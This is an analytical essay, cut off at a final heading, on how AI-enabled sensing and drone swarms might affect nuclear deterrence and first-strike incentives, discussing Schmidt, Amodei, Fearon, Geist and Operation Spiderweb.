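In *AI & Drones*, a 2026 Noema interview with Nathan Gardels, Schmidt, who used to run Google and later chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, said that nuclear strategy has always assumed that each side could strike back. As AI gets better at finding hidden submarines or mobile launchers, he said, "that premise disintegrates". He also thought data centres might become targets, and he urged the United States, China and Russia to discuss these dangers as the Cold War powers once discussed limits on nuclear tests. Schmidt has a business interest in military AI, having worked on AI-powered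 drones for Ukraine through ventures such as White Stork and Swift Beat.

He gave no evidence that AI is close to finding these forces and didn't say how much better it would have to become. Most of the interview was about Ukraine, where he has seen drones and sensors make almost any movement near the front dangerous. But a front line is a fairly narrow strip with both armies' drones close by. A missile truck in Siberia or a submarine in mid-ocean is much further from the enemy's sensors, so we can infer little about either from Ukraine.

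Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which provides AI to American intelligence and defence agencies, was more tentative in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He imagines AI so capable that it amounts to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and fears that a dictatorship with such a system could conquer other countries using swarms of drones. Its victims could threaten nuclear retaliation, but Amodei suggests that powerful AI might "devise ways to detect and strike nuclear submarines", manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He accepts that perhaps none of this is feasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to count on that.

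In his notes he adds that democracies should make their nuclear forces more secure, though nobody knows which defences would work against powerful AI. He also doubts that a country would fire nuclear weapons at a drone swarm, even one that might conquer it, so an attacker might ignore its nuclear threat without having found any of its submarines.

Amodei wants the United States and its allies to stay ahead in AI, partly by refusing to sell China advanced chips. But if a large lead in AI makes submarines easier to find, as he worries it could, an American lead would endanger Russian and Chinese submarines. Amodei might answer that democracies are less likely to abuse such a lead, but crisis stability also depends on whether Russian and Chinese leaders believe that.

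Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI quantify a similar concern in *AI and International Security* (2026). They consider a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times faster. Ten years at that speed would bring a century of progress, so in 2040 navies would have the sensors they might otherwise have expected in 2130. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one first went to sea, sensing technology would already be fifty years beyond the level planners had expected by the time that submarine retired.

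Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and decline to predict dates. The example shows why a navy should worry about buying submarines that must stay hidden for decades. But ten times faster research wouldn't necessarily produce sensors that detect submarines ten times further away, and the same AI could speed up research into quieter submarines. Navies would also have to build the new sensors and learn to use them. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that armed forces' ability to absorb AI matters more than the technology itself, because they can't benefit from technology they are unable to absorb.

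### Following a missile truck

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker must detect a possible target, identify it, track it and hit it before it drives away. AI would help most with detection and identification. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already collects more satellite images, intercepted signals and aircraft data than its analysts can examine. Software could go through this material much faster. It could also learn to recognize Chinese launchers from public photographs, since China parades them through Beijing.

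Missile crews can avoid detection by parking in tunnels, stretching netting over roads, and moving in short bursts at night or under cloud. Darkness and cloud will protect them less as countries launch more radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud. In a crisis, a government could also attack the satellites, although its rival might take that as the start of a war.

Launchers are hard to identify because they are rare. Suppose a country has 100 launchers among 100,000 trucks of similar size. Software that recognises 99 per cent of the launchers, but mistakes 1 per cent of ordinary trucks for launchers, would flag 99 real targets and about 1,000 false ones. An attacker with a limited number of warheads couldn't hit them all, so it would need other evidence, such as radio signals, to shorten the list. The defender can lengthen the list by building decoys that look and move like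 launchers.

Tracking is then difficult because, as Horowitz pointed out, the trucks keep moving. After 15 minutes, a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it was last seen. If it can go in any direction, the attacker has to search about 310 square kilometres, and four times as much after half an hour. Roads would limit the truck's choices, but the attacker would still have a large area to search.

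In most of the unclassified studies, according to Winter-Levy, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher could be with nuclear warheads. AI could make this more practical by shrinking that area, so that the attacker needs fewer warheads per launcher. The defender can enlarge the area again by making its launcher trucks drive faster, even if its AI is much worse than its rival's. Doubling a truck's speed quadruples the area it could be in.

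A country with good AI could also use it to hide its forces. In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) expect new technologies to help states watch launchers, submarines and bombers continuously, but also to give their owners new ways to deceive observers. Lalwani cites a similar argument by Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation, who thinks AI could improve military deception enough to offset advances in surveillance.

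### Following a submarine

Submarines are harder to find than truck-mounted missiles because seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic signals. Navies mostly have to listen for submarines instead, but only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and the ocean distorts it. Modern submarines also make very little noise, and commercial shipping gets louder every year. Winter-Levy mentions that nuclear submarines have sometimes collided because neither crew could detect the other.

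AI might pick out faint sounds that a human operator would miss, and combine them with other clues. A steel hull slightly disturbs the local magnetic field, and a moving submarine can leave a wake on the surface that satellite radar may detect. Pimpale (2026) says in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that satellites sending pulses of light into the water could find even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, though only in clear weather. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* warns that AI might eventually coordinate swarms of uncrewed vessels to find and stalk submarines.

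In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez examined several technologies for finding submarines, including AI, quantum sensors, sensors in space and advanced acoustics. He found that only AI processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, offers a real improvement, and that the improvement is incremental. He concluded that none of these technologies poses a meaningful near-term threat to submarine forces that can survive today.

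Some submarines have been much easier to find than others, depending on whose they were, who was hunting them and where (Cote 2019). From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy could often follow Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. American submarines could sail straight into the ocean from either coast.

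Horowitz describes how sensors in chokepoints could report a passing submarine in real time. But even for British and Chinese submarines, which must use known routes, he thinks a navy would need so many sensors that batteries and miniature electronics would first have to improve. A detection at a chokepoint also shows only where a submarine was at that moment. At five knots, it could be 120 nautical miles away a day later and 840 after a week.

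To keep track of a submarine, something would have to follow it. Underwater drones are the obvious candidates, but they are small, have limited power, and can't easily report back without being detected. Winter-Levy thinks a navy would need an enormous number of them to watch even part of an ocean, and some would have to operate where the enemy could sabotage them.

The submarine's owner can also confuse the search by playing a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. TechRadar's *Could AI soon make dozens of billion-dollar nuclear stealth attack submarines* lists other countermeasures, including sounds that imitate marine life, decoy drones, and cyberattacks that corrupt the detection software.

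Better sensors can also protect submarines. Clark and Walton, writing for the Hudson Institute, say that China and Russia have filled their nearby seas with sensors and can send ships and aircraft after whatever the sensors detect. An American submarine trying to follow a Russian one there might become the target. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) likewise finds that the technologies for hunting missile submarines can defend them. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick expects these submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least another 20 years.

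### The chance of destroying every submarine

An attacker that finds and sinks one submarine still has to deal with the others. If a country has N submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent probability q of destroying each one, the probability of destroying all of them is q^N.

| Chance of destroying each submarine (q) | All of 4 | All of 8 | All of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.0002 |
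| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

An attacker with a 50 per cent chance of destroying each of four submarines has only a 6 per cent chance of destroying them all. Raising the chance against each submarine to 90 per cent increases this to 66 per cent, which leaves about one chance in three that at least one survives. To be 95 per cent sure of destroying all four, the attacker needs a chance of nearly 99 per cent against each.

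That requirement is hard to meet because q covers every step from detection to the hit. If detection, identification, tracking and attack each succeed 90 per cent of the time, q is about 0.66, and the chance of destroying all four submarines falls to 19 per cent.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that each submarine's chance of survival is independent of the others'. A navy's submarines often share a design and follow similar routines, so a method that finds one will probably find the others. Suppose a new sensor has a 50 per cent chance of working. If it works, the attacker has a 98 per cent chance of destroying each submarine, and if it doesn't, a 2 per cent chance. Each submarine's overall chance of being destroyed is still 50 per cent, but the chance of losing all four rises from 6 per cent to 46 per cent. With twelve submarines of the same type, it is still 39 per cent.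 A country would do better to keep some of its weapons in silos or on bombers, which a breakthrough in undersea sensing wouldn't expose.

The shared risk is also a problem for the attacker, because in the same example there is a 46 per cent chance that all four submarines survive. An attacker would want to know whether its sensor worked before relying on it. It could learn something by trying to follow submarines in peacetime, but as Winter-Levy points out, it couldn't rehearse attacking all of them at once.

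Even one surviving submarine might be enough to deter an attack. Winter-Levy says a submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker could lose many of its cities even if it sank all but one. In the break-even calculation, L1 therefore stays high until the attacker is almost certain of destroying every submarine.

Some strategists think an imperfect attack could still be worthwhile. American policy has long aimed at limiting damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists disagree, arguing that even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would cause an intolerable disaster. The disagreement matters because AI is much more likely to help an attacker destroy most of an enemy's weapons than all of them. If leaders believe in limiting damage, AI could make a first strike more tempting long before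 it could prevent retaliation.

### Other ways to block retaliation

An attacker doesn't have to destroy every weapon if it can stop the surviving ones from being used effectively. Lalwani and Winter-Levy consider two other ways to defeat a second strike: disabling the systems through which leaders order one, and shooting down the missiles.

The United States has more than 150 of those command systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI might help find mobile command posts, but it would do little against bunkers 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct nuclear hit. Winter-Levy is least sure about cyberattacks. AI might find flaws that let an attacker delay the order to retaliate, giving the attacker more time to hunt for submarines and mobile missiles.

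But an intruder would probably have to stay inside the network for a long time, and if the enemy noticed, it might think a nuclear attack was beginning. Testing the attacker's software on the real network would carry the same risk. Even a successful attack on communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which their commanders open if they conclude that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

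Missile defence interceptors would have less than half an hour to stop perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, surrounded by decoys. AI could help distinguish warheads from decoys if it had good training data, but rivals can hide that data or stage misleading tests. Winter-Levy cites American discussions of spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

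These methods might achieve more together than alone, since a defence could stop missiles that the first strike missed. But the defence would have to be extremely good. If one surviving submarine fired 200 warheads and the defence stopped 90 per cent of them, 20 would still get through.

### If one country gets far ahead

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks cost has been the real obstacle to disarming a nuclear rival. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. A country with a large lead might then be able to afford radar satellites that watch the oceans almost continuously, underwater drones that follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Its rival could build more missiles, but each might cost more than the leader would spend to counter it.

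His evidence is that much aerospace spending goes on mental work, which AI could take over. At the launch companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales for another 21 or 22 per cent. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

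Pimpale's example of missile defence needs a bigger saving than the one he predicts. He supposes that AI cuts the cost of an interceptor a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, while the missile it must stop costs $1 million. The tenfold fall he predicts would bring the interceptor only to $1 million, the same as the missile. Cheap engineering also can't remove the physical limits on detecting submarines through seawater. Pimpale says that radar can detect submarine wakes only in certain conditions, and that neither kind of satellite could follow a submarine consistently without help from drones.

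The lead would also have to last long enough for the country to build all of this. Rivals would notice thousands of new satellites and could respond before the network was finished, but they might not notice better software for analysing data the United States already collects. Winter-Levy therefore thinks a rapid advance in intelligence analysis could create a more dangerous period than a huge construction programme, because the threatened country might not know it had to adapt.

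He and Lalwani admit that their confidence in deterrence depends on how fast AI improves. If AI went from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months, countermeasures might come too late. Even then, they expect armed forces to move more slowly than the technology, because a military would have to test the new system and change its plans, and a president would have to believe its results. Lalwani asks whether a president would accept without question that AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, it did not attack the Soviet Union, though it had far less to fear then than it would from a rival with hidden submarines.

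### Confidence and the fear of being found

Horowitz (2026) argues mainly that nuclear states will take fewer dangerous risks with AI if they are confident that they can retaliate. He suggests that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, such as the Poseidon torpedo, may reflect its belief that its conventional forces are weaker than those of the United States. The US Air Force, by contrast, planned to keep a crew aboard its new B-21 bomber.

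Horowitz presents this as a prediction that the coming years will test. If he is right, AI that finds hidden forces would make a rival more vulnerable and less confident, and that loss of confidence would make the rival more willing to automate its own response.

Militaries can also overestimate what the technology can do. Horowitz expects many military uses of AI to begin with a period of excessive trust, followed by one of excessive distrust, before people learn what the systems can do. He worries most about the early period, when a military might take chances in a crisis because it wrongly thinks AI has improved its surveillance. An attacker that fully trusts a mediocre submarine detector could be more dangerous than one that doubts a better detector.

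The country that thinks its forces are visible may also act dangerously, whether or not it is right. *Against racing to AGI* warns that "the mere impression" of such a capability could push nuclear powers towards hair-trigger alert, where they would have to take even ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. Winter-Levy adds that a worried government might cut down on radio messages, let lower-level commanders decide when to fire, or make its missile trucks drive faster, which causes accidents. Its rival would see launchers leaving their bases and might not be able to tell whether the government was hiding them or preparing to use them. In the break-even calculation, fear of the sensor has raised L2 for one side and p for the other, even if the sensor doesn't work.

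Such fears are hard to dispel because a government can count its rival's satellites but can't easily check how well its rival's software interprets their images. A country that had learned to find submarines would want to keep it secret, and one that hadn't might be content to leave its enemies unsure. Amodei raises the related possibility that countries will disagree about whether deterrence still works. One government might stand firm in a crisis because it thinks its submarines are safe, while the other thinks it can sink them.

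Lalwani recommends that governments check their nuclear systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit and have AI experts and nuclear planners talk to each other. She also wants governments to be careful about describing AI as a wonder weapon they must build first. Company leaders would do well to be careful about this too, because Russian and Chinese planners can't inspect American software and may have to judge it partly by what people like Schmidt say about it.

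## Eric Schmidt's claim that rival forces of a million drones would deter attack

Schmidt worries that AI will weaken nuclear deterrence by exposing submarines, but he also thinks it could create a new kind of deterrence between armies of drones. If two countries each had a million drones and used AI to plan their battles, he argues, neither would dare attack, because neither could predict what the other would do. Researchers have long disagreed about whether such uncertainty prevents wars or causes them. Deterrence would also depend on whether the side that attacks first could destroy the other's drones before they take off.

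### What Schmidt argued

Schmidt set out an early version of this argument in May 2025, in the Milken Institute's *The Future of Warfare*, and a fuller one that September in an interview on the All-In podcast, transcribed in Speak AI's *Eric Schmidt on AI, the Battle with China*. Shortform's *Eric Schmidt on AI, the Battle with China* (2025) dates the episode to 24 September. The hosts mention other speakers from All-In's conference in Los Angeles earlier that month, so the interview was very probably recorded there.

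Schmidt argued that armies will come to prefer drones to tanks and artillery, because a drone that sells for $4,000 or $5,000 can destroy an American tank that costs $30 million. Once both sides have drones, most of the fighting will be between them, with the people far behind. Eventually each side might have a million, and each would use reinforcement learning to plan its attack and defence. Military planners now compare armies by counting weapons, but they wouldn't be able to see the plans the other side had made with its software. A battle this large would also wreck the infrastructure of both countries. He concluded that attacking would do either side more harm than good, so both would hold back.

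Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. The program tries an action, receives a score, and learns to choose high-scoring actions more often. To learn to command drones, it might fight millions of simulated battles against copies of itself, gaining points for each enemy drone destroyed and losing points for each of its own. It could discover tactics that no officer had thought of. Schmidt thinks armies will need such programs because people can't direct so many drones at once. In September 2026 he told NBC News that a computer could manage a swarm of a thousand drones but a human could not, according to Dagens PS's *Varningen*.

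Schmidt's drone company Swift Beat is now called Perennial Autonomy, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). In May 2026 the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $500 million, Army Times reported in *Pentagon inks $500 million deal with Perennial Autonomy for counter-drone tech* (2026). In September the company came first in the long-range category of a Pentagon contest for cheap attack drones, according to TechRadar's *US drone company owned by Google's former CEO*.

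In May, Schmidt said that his argument "may be naive". Later in that conversation, he repeated a senior Pentagon official's warning that so much weaponry overhead would be "sort of destabilizing in terms of deterrence". Patricia Jaworek of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks, reports that he also said "we do not have a theory of deterrence going forward".

### Unknown plans and known odds

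A general who cannot predict the enemy's plan can still have a good idea of who will win. Suppose an attacker can go north or south, and the defender can guard only one route. The attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time on the unguarded route and 50 per cent on the guarded one. Each side's best strategy is to choose at random, so neither can predict the other's choice, but the attacker knows that it will win 70 per cent of the time.

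Reinforcement learning is well suited to finding strategies of this kind. After a million simulated battles, a program could estimate commanders' chance of winning without predicting individual enemy moves. The estimate might be badly wrong, because the simulated enemy would only be the programmers' guess at the real one. But leaders might find it more reassuring than they should, particularly if the software had beaten every opponent they had tried it against. Schmidt assumes that people will fear a battle they can't predict, but a confident forecast could reduce that fear.

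Schmidt considers only how uncertainty about the course of a war could deter an attack. In the break-even calculation, that uncertainty may raise L1, the expected loss from striking first, which favours restraint. But a government that can't see the enemy's plan also can't rule out an imminent attack. This may raise p, its estimate of the chance of being attacked, which favours striking first.

### Fearon on private information

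In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why governments fight when war does both sides so much harm. If they could foresee the result, they could agree to a similar division of the disputed stakes and avoid that harm. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives the example of a strong country with an 80 per cent chance of beating a weak one. Both would do better to split the stakes roughly in proportion to their strength than to fight.

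Fearon's first explanation is that each government has private information about its own strength and determination, and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, and a war would do damage worth 20 to each of them. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each expects to gain 30 from fighting (half of 100, minus 20), so both prefer an equal split. But if each has secret reasons to think its own chance is 80 per cent, each expects to gain 60, and no division of 100 can give both that much.

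Countries could correct their mistakes about each other's strength if they could prove how strong they were. A government can show missiles to a foreign inspector without making them much less useful. It would be more reluctant to demonstrate its battle software, because the enemy could train its own software against whatever it saw. Announcing that the software was excellent would not convince the enemy, because a government with bad software would say the same thing. A million drones directed by secret software would therefore create the conditions in which Fearon expects bargaining to fail.

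The size of the damage partly supports Schmidt's claim. If the war in the example cost each side 40 instead of 20, each would expect to gain only 40 from fighting, even while overestimating its chances, and an equal split would again be better for both. Uncertainty also supports his claim if it makes both sides pessimistic. Two governments that each feared they had only a 20 per cent chance of winning would not want to fight, whatever their real chances.

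Recent experience gives little reason to expect pessimism. Russia's leaders attacked Ukraine in 2022 expecting a quick victory, and they were bolder because they didn't know how well Ukraine would resist. Schmidt told his Milken audience that he had underestimated Russia's ability to recover and adapt, even though he had visited the front and talked to the people fighting there.

Fearon's theory doesn't prove that secret battle plans would cause a war, either. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Erik Gartzke replies that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. He compares explaining why a particular crisis ended in war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Two governments may misjudge each other for years without fighting.

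### Geist on the fog of war

Edward Geist of RAND, whose argument about deception came up in connection with missile trucks, makes a more scholarly case for the benefits of uncertainty. His book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) is about nuclear forces. According to a review by Karadeniz (2025), Geist thinks that AI can't show a country everything its enemy has, even in principle, because there are limits to what anyone can infer from incomplete and misleading evidence.

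AI can also make the evidence more misleading. Geist describes "fog-of-war machines", systems of deception that combine AI-generated fakes, imitation signals and tricks that fool radar. A country using one might show its enemy a hundred plausible missile launchers when only ten are real. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises the result as a fog that could allow nuclear deterrence to hold.

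Geist and Schmidt both expect uncertainty to make governments cautious, but they mean different kinds of uncertainty. In Geist's argument, the attacker doesn't know where the enemy's weapons are, so it can't count on destroying them, which raises L1 directly. Schmidt's attacker is unsure what the enemy plans to do with its weapons. That uncertainty is much less of an obstacle if the weapons are in a warehouse the attacker can hit.

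Schmidt could strengthen his argument by borrowing Geist's, since drones are small and easy to hide. A country with a million of them in barns, garages and shipping containers would be very hard to disarm. But the same concealment would let it move drones into position for a surprise attack, and its rival would know that. Missile submarines pose less of this problem because they can strike from far away. Most cheap drones have short ranges, so an attacker has to move them near their targets first, and hiding them there looks like preparation for an attack.

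### Whether both sides would be ruined

If a drone war would destroy both countries whoever began it, the break-even probability is close to 1 and fear gives neither side a reason to strike first. Schmidt doesn't need reinforcement learning or secret plans to reach this conclusion, because the same conclusion followed from nuclear weapons without either. His argument depends mainly on mutual destruction, so it matters whether a million drones could cause it.

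In Schmidt's example, a drone carrying two kilograms of explosive destroys a tank. A million such drones would carry 2,000 tonnes, while the bomb dropped on Hiroshima had a yield equivalent to about 15,000 tonnes of TNT. This comparison understates the harm drones could do, because each one can be aimed at a vulnerable target such as a transformer or a fuel tank, but they would have to reach those targets. In May 2025 Schmidt said that Ukraine aimed to build ten million drones that year, and that the vast majority were simple models flown by a pilot watching through a camera. Such drones have made the front lethal, but they can't fly far enough to devastate the country behind it.

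The war between Ukraine and Russia is also the closest existing test of drone forces on this scale. Both countries have used enormous numbers of drones for years and kept fighting without losing everything. But the war began before either side had so many drones, so it can't show whether such forces would have deterred the first attack.

One of the All-In hosts raised a related objection. He said that unless the two forces were perfectly balanced, they would destroy each other's drones until one side ran out, and the side with some left would win, as in a traditional artillery duel. Schmidt replied that "there's no winners in war" and that both sides' infrastructure would be gone by then. Yet a few minutes later he predicted that after several waves of drones, people would still have to cross the line. If one army can cross and the other can't stop it, the first has won something, even with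 terrible losses, and a government that wanted the territory enough might accept those losses.

Schmidt gave better support for his view in a 2026 interview with Gardels, where he considered a defence that stopped 97 per cent of Iranian drones and missiles over the Strait of Hormuz. He said the remaining 3 per cent would be enough to sink a tanker or hit an oil terminal, and much of the disruption would then come from insurers raising their prices. Against a million drones, the same defence would let 30,000 through. If both sides had enough long-range drones, a war could therefore be disastrous for everyone. But this prospect deters an attack only if the side attacked first would still have drones to retaliate with.

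### When it pays to shoot first

Suppose each side has 1,000 drones in storage. One side sends some of its drones to destroy the other's stored drones, and every drone it sends is used up. Let k be the average number of stored drones each attacking drone destroys.

| k | Drones sent | Enemy drones destroyed | Attacker has left | Enemy has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 600 | 300 | 400 | 700 |
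| 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |

When k is 0.5, the attacker has used 600 drones to destroy 300 and is now outnumbered. When k is 2, it has disarmed the enemy and still has half its force. Judged by numbers alone, attacking first gives an advantage only when k is greater than 1. Because the same is true for both sides, a k of 2 gives each a reason to fear the other, and the reciprocal fear that Schelling described can begin.

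The value of k depends on how the defender stores its drones and how well it protects them. Say that half the attacking drones get past the defences, that 40 per cent of those find a shed with drones in it, and that each shed holds ten. Then k is 0.5 × 0.4 × 10, or 2. If the defender keeps only two drones in each shed, k falls to 0.4. It also falls to 0.4 if the defender keeps ten to a shed but stops 90 per cent of the attackers. Decoy sheds would lower it further. Missile designers met the same problem during the Cold War when they put several warheads on one missile, because a single incoming warhead could then destroy several before launch.

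Cheap defences would therefore strengthen the deterrence Schmidt describes more than additional attack drones would. His company makes both a strike drone, the Hornet, and an interceptor, the Merops. The American army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, put the price of a Merops at about $15,000, against $30,000 to $50,000 for the Iranian-designed Shahed drones it shoots down. If both countries bought only interceptors, k would fall on both sides and attacking first would become less attractive. Buying more strike drones would not by itself raise k, but a country with enough of them could attack more of its enemy's storage sites at once.

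In a speech reported by Fortune (2025), Schmidt also described high-flying surveillance drones that would watch a border and call in bombing drones. He said this combination would make it "essentially impossible" to invade a country by land, and asked for some government money for the companies that want to build such systems. His argument is one of deterrence by denial, and it doesn't depend on the enemy being uncertain. Palmer Luckey makes a similar case for defending Taiwan with large numbers of autonomous weapons.

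The example leaves out production. A country that built ten million drones a year, as Ukraine hoped to, would replace a million in about five weeks. An attacker that destroyed its stock would gain only a short advantage unless it could also destroy the factories or win the war in that time. This makes a first strike on drones less decisive than one on nuclear missiles, which take years to replace.

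An attacker may also have better targets than the drones. Schmidt told Gardels that drone operators had become the most valuable targets on the battlefield, and said at the Milken Institute that radio links had mattered far more in Ukraine than he had expected. If a thousand drones depend on one control centre, a single successful attack on it could leave them all useless, which would make k very high. Drones that can finish their mission without an operator would remove this weakness, but their owner would have less control over what they do.

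New tactics could give countries another reason to strike early. According to Schmidt, Russia copies Ukrainian innovations within six weeks. In a crisis, a country that had found a way through its rival's defences might think it had to attack within weeks or lose the advantage. This fits Fearon's second explanation for war, in which a country can't credibly promise not to use an advantage it may gain later, so its rival may prefer to fight before that happens.

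### What happens when swarms meet

Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Schmidt's in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They argued that swarms of autonomous weapons give an advantage to the side that attacks by surprise. A swarm can attack from many directions at once and overwhelm a defence that could have stopped the same weapons one at a time. A country that expects such an attack has reason to use its own swarm before losing it. In the drone example's terms, they expected k to be high.

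They also worried about how two swarms would interact. During a crisis, rival drones might patrol close to each other, each programmed to respond within seconds if the other side attacked. One side's software might mistake a sudden turn or a collision for the start of an attack and fire. The other side's software would then respond to a real attack. Each army could test its own program thoroughly and still miss this danger, because it can't test the two programs together without the enemy's cooperation.

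Something similar happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by nearly a tenth and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour, partly because automated trading programs were reacting to each other. Stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast, and they strengthened their rules for doing so afterwards, but no comparable authority could halt a battle between two hostile armies.

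Schmidt shares some of this concern. In 2024 he said that a computer should produce the battle plan and a person should authorise it, so that no weapon could decide on its own, according to DroneXL (2024). But by 2026 he expected people to supervise the drones without necessarily approving each shot. One reason he gave was jamming. A drone that loses contact with its operator must either abandon its mission or continue alone, and he thinks every serious army will have it continue. The other was what he called the "asymmetry of restraint". If one side requires human approval and the other doesn't, the cautious side may lose soldiers while it waits. He compared this to poison gas in the First World War, which both sides adopted after one had used it.

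These forecasts are hard to reconcile with his argument about deterrence, which relies on people being too afraid to start a battle whose course they can't predict, a fear that software doesn't have. People would presumably still decide whether to go to war. But if patrolling swarms can start shooting at each other within seconds, leaders may have to decide whether to stop a battle they never chose to start. The danger Altmann and Sauer describe is greatest when the swarms are close together and free to fire, so governments could reduce it by keeping them apart or by requiring approval for the first shot, even if not for later ones.

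### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine used drones in a surprise attack on the bases of Russia's long-range bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons. The Security Service of Ukraine ran the operation, which it called Spiderweb. President Volodymyr Zelensky said it took just over eighteen months to prepare and used 117 drones. Ukrainian agents smuggled the drones into Russia and hid them under the roofs of wooden cabins, which trucks then carried close to the airfields. The drivers reportedly didn't know what was inside. The roofs were opened by remote control and the drones flew out.

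They struck bases as far away as Belaya in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine, and Olenya in the Arctic. Russia's defence ministry acknowledged that aircraft had caught fire in two regions and said its forces had repelled attacks in three others.

Ukraine and Russia gave very different accounts of the damage. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, including about a third of Russia's cruise-missile bombers, and put the damage at $7 billion. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that the aircraft were only damaged and that Russia would repair them. Two American officials told Reuters that the attack had hit as many as 20 aircraft and destroyed around ten. Independent analysts who studied satellite images identified about a dozen destroyed or badly damaged planes, most of them Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers. The lower estimates are easier to trust, though serious damage doesn't always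 show in satellite images.

AI seems to have had a supporting role. Operators flew the drones remotely, partly over Russian mobile-phone networks. The Security Service said that some drones lost their signal, used AI to continue along a planned route, and detonated automatically at the target. Ukrainian reports said developers had used old Soviet aircraft in a museum to train the software to recognise the bombers' weak points. Outsiders can't check how many drones relied on this software, or whether the attack would have done much less damage without it. The months of smuggling and the choice of undefended targets probably mattered more than the AI.

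When cheap weapons attack expensive ones, the relevant comparison is the value of what each side loses, so a first strike can be worthwhile even when k is very low. If 117 drones destroyed ten aircraft in this attack, each drone destroyed fewer than 0.1 aircraft, far below the level of 1 at which attacking first gives a numerical advantage. But a bomber is worth vastly more than a small drone. At Schmidt's price of $5,000 each, the drones would have cost less than $600,000 altogether, not counting the trucks and the agents. Russia no longer makes either the Tu-95 or the Tu-22M3, so it can't order replacements.

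The operation also undermines Schmidt's claim about hidden plans. The attack worked because Russia could not see what Ukraine was planning. Ukraine did not need to predict a complicated Russian battle plan, because the bombers were parked in the open at known airfields. Uncertainty may discourage an attack when both sides expect a long battle between moving forces, but it does little to protect a parked aircraft from an attacker who knows where it is.

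Russia called the attacks terrorism, but Russian and Ukrainian negotiators met in Istanbul the day after the operation, as planned. A few days after the operation, Vladimir Putin told Donald Trump that he would have to respond. On the night of 5–6 June, Russia launched hundreds of drones and dozens of missiles at Kyiv and other cities. Its defence ministry described the strikes as retaliation, though Russia had already been attacking Ukrainian cities in much the same way. Analysts of satellite images later reported that Russia had moved some of its bombers to more distant bases.

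Russia's restraint is notable because its published nuclear doctrine allows it to consider using nuclear weapons after an attack on military sites whose loss would disrupt its ability to retaliate. After Spiderweb, Russia could still retaliate as devastatingly as before, because it had its missile submarines, silos and mobile launchers. Even so, Keith Kellogg, then Trump's envoy for Ukraine, warned that attacking part of an opponent's nuclear forces raises the risk of escalation, because nobody knows how the opponent will respond.

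The attack showed that distance from the front and ordinary air defences don't protect aircraft parked outdoors from small drones launched nearby. Other countries that keep bombers in the open have the same weakness, and they can reduce it with shelters, nets and interceptors, or by moving the aircraft around. Nothing in the operation suggests small drones could do the same to submarines at sea or missiles in silos, so a country that relied only on bombers for retaliation would have much more to fear than one that also has those weapons.

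Spiderweb can't show whether drones would tempt a country to start a war, because Russia had invaded more than three years earlier. Ukraine didn't have to estimate the probability of being attacked, since Russian bombers were already firing missiles at its cities. Destroying them protected Ukraine regardless of their nuclear role. Russia's response also doesn't show how a nuclear power would react if it found trucks carrying drones near its bases during a crisis with another nuclear power. It might reasonably conclude that a first strike was hours away.

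Less than two weeks later, on 13 June 2025, Israel opened a war against Iran partly with hidden drones. According to Israeli officials, its agents had smuggled the drones into Iran and used them against air defences and missile launchers. Israel's stated purpose was to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, which makes the attack mainly preventive in the sense used here, although the Israeli government called it preemptive. The drones were hardly the cause of the war, since the two countries had already exchanged missile attacks in 2024, and aircraft did most of the damage in 2025. But Iran did not find the drones in time, and they helped Israel suppress the weapons Iran would have used to defend itself and retaliate.

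## Palmer Luckey's Taiwan scenario and the case that AI weapons prevent war

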